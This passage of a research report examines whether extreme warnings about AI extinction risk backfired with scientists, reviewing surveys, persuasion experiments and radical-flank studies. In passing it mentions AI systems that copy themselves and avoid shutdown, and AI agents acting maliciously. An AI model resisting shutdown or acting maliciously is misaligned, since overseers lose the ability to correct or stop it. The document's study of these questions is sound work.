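AI Impacts also found that counterarguments had a large effect on people's estimates. In an early round, which listed some counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. After the pollsters cut the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Those 40 people are a tiny sample, but the result suggests caution in interpreting the events of 2023. Many scientists came across Yudkowsky's forecast in an article that also quoted people who thought it was nonsense. If they became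 more doubtful, the rebuttal may have been the cause, and that wouldn't be a backfire. The Munk Debate audience, which heard both sides, also moved slightly towards the sceptics. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, but Soares was there to answer them.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader of the post suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure, because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe and the average participant had started at 24%. If that is right, hearing a moderate figure can lead people who start above it to lower their estimates. It would probably raise the estimates of most outside scientists, because they start lower.

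Longer and more frightening texts have also changed the public's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views of it. To check that reading could change those views, they included a "Doomsday" condition, in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons".

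Afterwards, the 97 readers took a much gloomier view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not. The readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

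The finding about safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, and everyone got the same questions in the same order, so answers to the second set might have been gloomier even without the reading. They asked the question about society in the same words both times, so the large shift in its answers is easier to trust, although it measures a general opinion of AI and not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

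Unlike the other two studies, Hoes and Gilardi's had a comparison group that read nothing. People who saw headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than that group did. The difference was a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, and the evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. None of the three studies looked at scientists or measured whether readers thought better or worse of the people who had issued the warnings.

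### Machine-learning researchers and a vivid scenario

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned experts to read texts of different tones, but it mainly recruited machine-learning researchers rather than the outside scientists this report is about. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. He got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Some of the rest came from industry, and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

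Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one text and rated the statements again. One text was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field picked for its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. A third was an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The baseline text was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

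After reading the texts, participants were very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, as were the differences between the texts. They found the evidence and arguments in Russell's text the most convincing. Field reports that texts with an expert's backing did slightly better than alarmist ones or the news article, but this difference was not significant either.

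Field takes this as a sign that AI experts hold firm worldviews that a short text can't shift, but his sample was too small to establish that. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between groups this small, like the one in the just-world experiment with its 45 volunteers, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Field's study was somewhat more sensitive because it asked the same people twice, but it could still have missed an effect several times larger than those of typical climate messages. The 24 dropouts may also have skewed the results, because a researcher who found the assigned text ridiculous might well have closed the survey.

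Russell and Aschenbrenner also have different reputations and make different arguments, so even a clear preference for Russell's text would not have shown that its sober tone was the reason. Field did not vary the stated probability of extinction or design any condition to test the effect of proposing a drastic remedy.

The written comments show more clearly what annoyed people. Asked what was implausible or problematic in the reading, one participant complained that it offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a line on a graph into the future: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." A third called the reasoning bullshit and compared it to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI from the growth of computing power.

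Only the first of these complaints is about drama. The other two are about how the writer reached his conclusion, and a calmer version of the same extrapolation would presumably have drawn the same objections. Field published a selection of the comments, so readers can't tell from them how common each complaint was. One of the four comments he printed for this question complained that the United States was restricting AI too much.

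Field's participants were also less dismissive than those comments suggest. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so a scientist who calls the warnings exaggerated may still want somebody to work on the problem.

Many of these experts did not know the arguments well. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to consider the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and it could equally arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. At Harvard, people who knew more about the arguments did not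 start out with significantly different estimates from people who knew less.

### What persuaders learned from talking to academics

Field based his nine statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates in early 2022. Gates talked to 97 of them, nearly all chosen because they had submitted papers to major conferences, and presented two arguments to each. One was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that they will have reasons to avoid being shut down. The researchers were divided about both.

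Five or six months later, 51% of them said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. People may exaggerate such effects out of politeness, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean they became more concerned. Still, an hour of patient discussion seems to have affected people more than the short text in Field's survey did. Nearly everyone replied when contacted again, which would be surprising if many had found the subject insulting.

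Gates and a colleague also asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate how much they liked and agreed with some introductory readings on AI safety, and how informative they found them. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. In their comments, some disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Catering to these preferences will often get a writer a friendly reception, but nobody measured how far the readings changed the researchers' minds. In their favourite, a series of posts, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote little about extinction, so readers who thought extinction absurd had little to disagree with.

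Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, gives the most detailed account of how academics react to alarm. He was a doctoral student in Germany and had discussed AI safety in 100 to 200 conversations, talks and poster sessions, mostly with other doctoral students in machine learning. Most were more open than he expected. But he wrote that "most people really dislike alarmist attitudes", and that people took him less seriously if he opened with existential risk. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a neural network, and then asked what could go wrong with a much more powerful one.

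Hobbhahn's explanation is close to the Bayesian example of credibility loss. A listener who can't see how AI could cause extinction concludes that the speaker wants attention or is not a serious researcher. Hobbhahn admitted that he reacts similarly when people tell him that nuclear power plants or too much fertiliser will end civilisation.

These conversations took place before the TIME essay, so its talk of airstrikes can't have caused the dislike he describes. The mention of existential risk itself put people off, even when it came from a polite student who didn't claim to be certain. If outside scientists are similar, the mild warnings of 2023 would have met some of the same resistance even if Yudkowsky had written nothing.

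First reactions may also be misleading. A reader asked Hobbhahn whether anyone had come to accept a real risk of extinction. He answered that this probably never happened in the first conversation, but that several people had found the argument interesting and then, over time, increasingly plausible. He found post-docs and professors the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He thought they might be protecting the field their status depended on, or might have seen too much hype come to nothing. He kept no systematic record and was trying to persuade people, so he may have remembered the receptive ones best.

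A comment beneath his post comes closest to evidence about outside scientists. An academic named Geoffrey, who works mainly with behavioural and biological scientists, had talked about AI safety with about 30 to 50 faculty members over six years. He said that almost everything in the post matched his experience, and that the reaction also depended on a colleague's politics. Left-leaning academics responded more to biased algorithms and unemployment, and libertarians to censorship and military misuse. He was surprised that conservatives were often quite receptive to arguments about extinction, and attributed this to their sense that civilisation is fragile.

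Geoffrey also described how AI safety can lose scientists for reasons unrelated to doom. Some of his brightest colleagues became excited when they heard that AI should share human values, because they studied those values. They asked whether people in AI safety would respect their expertise and want to work with them, and he had to answer "Probably not". He blamed the field's emphasis on technical knowledge of machine learning. This is one man's recollection, but a psychologist who got that answer could easily have ended up less enthusiastic about the whole subject than one who had only read an alarming article.

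### Eighty hours with the other side

A short talk or text might fail to persuade people because they don't have time to think it through. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt. In April and May 2023, just after the TIME essay appeared, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and two were experts in the field. Like outside scientists, the superforecasters had to judge an argument from someone else's discipline, but the institute did not choose them for being scientists.

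The two groups read, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed almost completely. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's went from 25% to 20%.

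Those figures show no sign of belief backfire, although someone who starts at 0.10% has little room to go lower. In the worried group, six members lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Those three lowered their estimates because they expected a more worried world to respond better, not because they had become more dismissive. Anyone who takes a falling p(doom) as evidence that a warning backfired has to rule out this explanation first.

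The sceptics gave very low estimates of the risk, but they still cared about AI's future. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group.

The groups disagreed largely because they found different kinds of evidence convincing. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would sway them. One question that mattered a good deal to both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. To show how informative such a question could be, the institute described a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would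 raise her estimate to about 3.4%, and a no would lower it to about 0.4%. Some AI agents have since acted maliciously, so the same sceptics might give higher figures today.

If outside scientists think like these forecasters, a warning's evidence may matter more to them than its wording. A calm essay and an angry one with the same reasoning would both change their views little. This is an inference from 11 sceptics, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly with the other group.

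Scholars who collaborate with their intellectual opponents rarely abandon their original theory. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked academics who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Scientists who disagree about far less emotional subjects behave in a similar way, so the deadlock over AI is not much evidence that extreme rhetoric has poisoned this debate.

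### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares how outside scientists react to a mild warning and an extreme one. A suitable experiment would randomly assign physicists, biologists, psychologists and economists to read one version of a short essay. Every version with a warning would contain the same technical argument and differ only in the stated probability or the remedy.

| Version | Stated chance of extinction | Proposed remedy |
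|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | International register of AI chips |
| Near-certain | 99% | International register of AI chips |
| Airstrike | 10% | The same register, enforced by airstrikes if necessary |
| Comparison | None | None; an essay on an unrelated subject |

Comparing the near-certain version with the mild one would isolate the effect of the stated probability, and comparing the airstrike version with the mild one would isolate the effect of the proposed remedy. We can't separate these effects in reactions to the TIME essay because it combined the two. The comparison group is needed to tell whether a warning backfires, making readers more sceptical than no warning would, or merely fails to persuade them. If the airstrike version raised estimates by one point and the mild version by four, mentioning airstrikes would have made the argument less persuasive without making it backfire.

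The scientists would estimate the risk as an exact number before and after reading, so that a fall from 4% to 0.5% would show up. They would also rate how much they trusted the writer's judgement, to reveal any loss of credibility. Half should answer the trust question first and the other half the risk question, because answering one may affect the answer to the other. To measure spillover, the researchers could then show everyone the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, under the names of different people, and ask whether those signatories deserve a hearing.

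Putting Yudkowsky's name on the essay would mix the effect of the text with the effect of his reputation, since many scientists now have an opinion of him. Using an unknown writer's name would avoid this, but would leave out the reputation he had built up over twenty years, which may be part of what scientists reacted to in 2023. With enough participants, the researchers could test both names.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, the study would need about 390 readers per version, or nearly 1,600 in all. If only a tenth replied, as in Field's survey, the researchers would have to write to almost 16,000 scientists. Testing two writers separately would double these numbers.

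To test the effect of repetition, the researchers could send more messages a few weeks apart, some from the same writer and some from another, and see whether trust and belief fall as they did in the Bayesian example. They would also need to record which version each dropout had read, because the scientists most annoyed by a warning would be the most likely to stop answering.

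## Did scientists' estimates of the risk fall after 2023?

Repeated surveys are a rougher test than an experiment. If the warnings of 2023 made a profession more dismissive, its members should have lowered their estimates of the danger afterwards. The best series with surveys from before and after March 2023 covers AI researchers, so it is only weak evidence of what physicists or biologists came to think.

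### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 round closed nearly eight months before the TIME essay appeared, and its 2023 round opened about six months after the essay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778, but most questions went to a random subset of them. The table shows the three questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes that both rounds included.

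| Question | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, both years | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance of the same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI | 162 | 661 | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome if machines come to outdo humans at every task | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 14% | 9% |

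Small changes in wording greatly affect the answers to these surveys. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question should get lower answers than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Answers from different years can therefore be reliably compared only when the question stays the same.

On the two questions about extinction, the estimates barely changed. By a standard calculation, the change in the first mean was between a fall of 3.3 percentage points and a rise of 4.3, and in the second between a fall of 5.6 and a rise of 3.4. These ranges rule out a collapse in concern but not a modest decline. The medians don't show small changes well, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and many could change their minds a little while the median stayed at 5%.

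The third question provides the best evidence that scepticism hardened. It asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by five percentage points, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. With more than 3,200 answers across the two years, these declines are unlikely to be due to chance. But the average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, so answers moved towards the middle of the scale. Researchers who had come to see the warnings as hysterical would more naturally have moved towards the good end.

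Other answers don't suggest a more dismissive mood either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of the same paper that the share of respondents who blamed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of the research fell from 59% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

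The average could also have stayed level because researchers split, with some growing more alarmed and others more scornful. A split should have spread the answers out, but the standard deviation barely changed, going from 22.1 to 23 points on the first question and from 26.2 to 26 on the second. The middle half of the answers also spanned an equally wide range in both years. If the warnings polarised AI researchers, the effect was too small to show up in this survey.

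The two rounds did not have the same respondents, so they can't show how any individual's views changed. The 2023 round also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. That seems to have made little difference, since respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

These figures are out of date, since they come from a time when GPT-4 was the newest model causing concern. The survey team ran another round in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the project, still described its results as "coming soon".

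### What a level average could hide

Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton and Bengio publicly backed warnings of extinction, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have raised researchers' estimates. If the TIME essay lowered the average by three points and everything else raised it by three, the survey would show no change. The survey also had no questions about whether respondents had read the essay or what they thought of its author, so it can't be used to measure a loss of credibility.

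Some evidence suggests that new models changed researchers' expectations. In 2022, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. This might help to explain why only the third question showed a fall, since it was the only one in which respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist. Perhaps researchers became less pessimistic about what the machines would do but more convinced that somebody would build them, and the two changes cancelled out in the other two questions, which asked about extinction. But neither extinction question set a deadline, so expecting the machines thirteen years earlier shouldn't have altered the answers much.

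Such estimates can vary considerably between surveys for no obvious reason. In 2019, another team asked 524 researchers from two of the same conferences about the long-run outcome of human-level AI. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The AI Impacts median for a similar question was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. If the 2% figure had appeared in 2023, many people would have concluded that Yudkowsky's warnings had backfired.

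### The people who refused to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 round, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to being told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted careful analysis of particular risks instead of a poll about how much to worry.

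Dietterich's objection is a fair criticism of the third question in the table, which makes that assumption. It applies less well to the other two, which ask about "future AI advances" and let respondents answer zero. He also said the problem was the same "as in previous years", so his refusal is poor evidence that the events of 2023 changed his attitude.

If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Grace (2025) concedes in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of her method, that some people decline because of their opinions. In 2024 her team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One motive they gave was that long-term risks were getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". From this tiny sample, Grace guesses that opinion might account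 for about a tenth of refusals, though she thinks even that is unlikely.

Her guess is enough for a rough calculation. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded. Suppose a tenth of the other 85%, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, didn't respond because they put the risk at exactly zero, and the remaining nonrespondents resembled the people who answered. The true average on the first question would then be 0.915 × 16.2%, or about 14.8%. The median would still be 5%, because so many respondents chose that number. Refusals would have to be far more common, or far more closely tied to opinion, for the typical AI researcher to firmly reject the risk.

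The test for a backfire, though, is whether refusals increased. Grace gives a response rate of roughly 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023. In the worst case, the whole difference consists of researchers who would have answered before the warnings but now refused in disgust, and who all put the risk at zero. Adding them back would lower the 2023 average from 16.2% to 14.3% (16.2% × 15/17). That is 1.4 points below the 2022 figure, a difference well inside the margin of error. The response rate could also have fallen for more ordinary reasons, such as the much larger mailing list.

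The team also tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and respondents could receive $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. The most reassuring evidence is that the median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had no obvious cause to promote.

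Grace is defending her own work, and not every check was favorable. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. But seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

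Researchers who object to the survey may still be counted in its average. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed it and later regretted doing so, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. His answers count as much as anyone else's. Dietterich refused to take part, but his refusal isn't clear evidence of what estimate he would have given.

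### A low ranking is not a low probability

A larger survey seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking thousands of researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. The University College London team collected the answers in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out when an early version of the paper appeared.

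The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 replies into categories, placing some replies in up to three.

| Main worry | Share |
|---|---:|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Someone who feared that AI might escape human control could be counted under "alignment and control" instead of "existential risk", although loss of control is the usual route to extinction in the warnings. The last three rows add up to 8.4%, which is an upper limit because some replies may appear in more than one row. Even 8.4% is a small minority, but it would be level with misinformation.

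More importantly, respondents were ranking their worries, not estimating how likely anything was. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction some day and be certain that criminals are already using it for fraud. If asked for one worry, she may well name fraud, because it is happening now and she can do something about it. She would not be counted in the 3%, even though her estimate of the extinction risk would match the median in the AI Impacts survey.

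This combination was common among the AI Impacts respondents. In 2023 they also rated how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, yet the typical respondent gave extinction or a similar outcome a 5% chance. Field's participants held similarly mixed views.

The London team sometimes claimed more than it had measured. The title of one of its own accounts, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, continues with the answer "Our survey suggests not." The survey suggests only that few researchers are more concerned about extinction than about anything else. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for probabilities, because they think such questions hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. That choice is reasonable,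 but it means they can't say how many researchers consider extinction a serious possibility.

Both surveys depend on volunteers, especially the London one. Its team invited 99,516 people who had posted papers in AI-related fields. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited.

The London survey has been run only once, so it can't show whether worry about extinction rose or fell after the TIME essay, but it suggests that this worry is related to researchers' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely as the first group to complain of hype. One respondent complained that people see AI as evil, "as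 if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

### What about scientists in other fields?

No one appears to have asked outside scientists the same survey question about extinction both before and after March 2023. The closest thing to a baseline is a 2022 forecasting project that included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. Grace and colleagues report that these specialists gave AI a median 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The project's AI experts said 3%, and its superforecasters 0.38%. So before the TIME essay, at least some experts in other fields took the danger about as seriously as AI experts did. But these specialists were used to thinking about catastrophes, and a typical chemist might have given a much lower figure.

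The London survey incidentally reached some outside scientists, because its mailing list included people from other sciences who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. About 230 respondents said their work involved AI only slightly or not at all. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report this group's worries separately, and because everyone in it had co-written papers on AI, it would be an odd sample of scientists as a whole.

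The most promising source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 63 computer scientists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's 2026 estimate of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population.

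The panel started two years too late to measure the effect of the TIME essay, and economists who agree to forecast AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are. But the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat its questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey wave that repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, about a year after the panel first answered it. If the institute also repeated the question about catastrophe and published the economists' answers separately, it could show whether the next extreme warning changes their estimates.

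## Do radical demands hurt or help more moderate voices?

Surveys of scientists' estimates can't show whether extreme warnings hurt or helped the people who gave milder ones. Suppose Yudkowsky's essay didn't change a biologist's estimate of the danger, but made her less willing to listen when Yoshua Bengio raises the same danger in calmer words. Her survey answer would stay the same. Or she might find Bengio more sensible than before, because she has now seen a much more drastic proposal.

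Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's most radical members do to its moderates. Radicals help when they make moderates look reasonable by comparison, as when one group smashes windows and another collects signatures. They do harm when people judge the whole movement by its least popular members, and spillover is a harm of this kind. Almost all the evidence is about how the public reacts to political movements, so it applies only loosely to outside scientists.

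### The civil rights movement's money

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while studying black activism in the United States. In a 1988 book, he tested the widespread belief that militants had cost moderate civil rights organisations their white supporters. He tracked the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reports his finding that the moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while two of the more radical groups took in less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white donors towards the moderates and not away from the cause. He also thought the radicals had helped to pass laws such as the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met old moderate demands.

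Morgan's main complaint is that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. The moderate groups' records, which matter most here, were more complete. But even perfect records would show only that donations grew while radicals were becoming prominent. News pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers could have prompted the donations without the militants. Moderates can also influence radicals, if a faction turns to radical tactics because the moderates are getting all the attention.

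Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent historical campaigns and also found that armed groups on the same side did not consistently help or hurt them.

### Radical aims and radical tactics

A group can be radical in its demands or in its tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated the two in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Willer and Feinberg had also run the just-world experiments on climate warnings.

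In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about an invented climate group. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully. The table shows average support for this moderate group on a 100-point scale.

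| First group's aim | First group peaceful | First group violent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use of fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Support for the moderates was nearly four points higher when the first group was violent, although nothing about the moderates had changed. The first group's aim made almost no difference. By a standard calculation, the true effect of the extreme aim is between a loss of about two points and a gain of about three, so the experiment would have detected a large spillover. The smaller experiment, on animal rights, showed the same pattern. In both, the moderates' benefit from the first group's violent tactics was only about 0.14 standard deviations.

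The radicals themselves lost much more support. In the animal rights experiment, people rated their support for the first group at 4.46 out of 7 when it wanted better conditions on farms, and 2.53 when it wanted humans to stop using animals. Its extreme aim reduced support twice as much as its extreme tactics did. Yet readers who turned against the group because of its demands were just as willing to support the moderate group. Extreme speakers can apparently lose an audience without reducing its support for moderates.

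Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favours contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears from a radical and a moderate months apart may remember only that both belong to the same movement. The climate data also showed a hint of guilt by association. After the researchers accounted for how popular participants thought the moderates were with other people, the remaining effect of the violent tactics was negative. Nobody in the experiments was trying to present the two groups as one, as a movement's opponents often do.

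### A blocked motorway

Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The blockade let researchers look for the effect outside the laboratory. Ozden and Ostarek (2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*) had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people just before it and 1,415 of them again just after. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), the team's main result, published in 2024, was that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

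Because the pollsters went back to the same people, a change in who answered is a less likely explanation than in most surveys. But the whole country could hear about the blockade, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the annual United Nations climate summit, which opened the day before the blockade began, may also have influenced opinion. A member of the team wrote in the Big Issue, a British magazine, that awareness of the protest made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth. That link fits the radical flank explanation better than a general rise in concern would. James Ozden, one of the researchers, described the effect to Grist, an environmental news site, as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

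Other studies of protest have found less benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. A more moderate group did not benefit. If the sample was split evenly between the four protests and a control condition, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough for a 98% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one in the American experiments.

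*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two smaller experiments. A violent flank raised support for the moderates in a dispute over a British university's catering, but in a campaign against fracking in the United States it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 British adults, which also found that extreme protest put people off the protesters but found no loss of support for the wider movement.

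Radical tactics therefore reliably hurt the people who use them. They sometimes help moderates a little, but in the French experiment they damaged the cause.

### Where the airstrike proposal fits

In his essay, Yudkowsky asked governments to use force, but he did not ask readers to block roads or break windows. Because the essay was radical in its aims, the most relevant finding is that a radical aim by itself neither raised nor lowered support for moderates. This finding gets the least attention. The M25 study is a poor match because Just Stop Oil's tactics were far more radical than its demand.

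The comparison is still loose. Banning fossil fuels within a year is economically drastic, but it doesn't involve bombing another country, and a reader may react to a proposal for violence much as she would to violence. Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment also doesn't fully separate radical tactics from radical speech, since the group with radical tactics sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Chenoweth and Schock cite a case study about speech, Deana Rohlinger's work on the American anti-abortion movement. She found that moderate organisations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid ones, but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence.

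These studies also measured support for organisations, whereas scientists who warn about AI want their colleagues to accept a claim about the world. Someone might donate to Friends of the Earth because it seems nicer than Just Stop Oil, but a physicist has no similar reason to raise her estimate of the probability of extinction because Bengio seems calmer than Yudkowsky. At most, the contrast might persuade her to read what Bengio wrote.

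### What AI safety experts were afraid of

Some people who work on AI safety think their more extreme colleagues have done harm. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, among other things, what big mistakes the field had made. Four thought some voices put people off with views that were too extreme or weird. They complained that Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster, and that PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, might become off-putting if it leaned further into protest.

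Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had a more practical objection: he thought the company Conjecture was doing outreach badly by opposing sensible policies for not going far enough, such as companies' promises to add safeguards as their models improve. Opposition like this can hurt moderates even if it doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

David Krueger, who helped promote the one-sentence statement of May 2023, disagreed with the four. He thought people in the field were too scared of phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention.

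The subject did not come up in every interview, so the other 13 did not necessarily disagree with these four. Everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to defend its approach. More importantly, these were insiders guessing how outsiders react. Other criticisms were more common. Nine interviewees thought the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, and eight thought it too insular. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, comes closest to being an outside scientist. She complained that AI safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult the social sciences.

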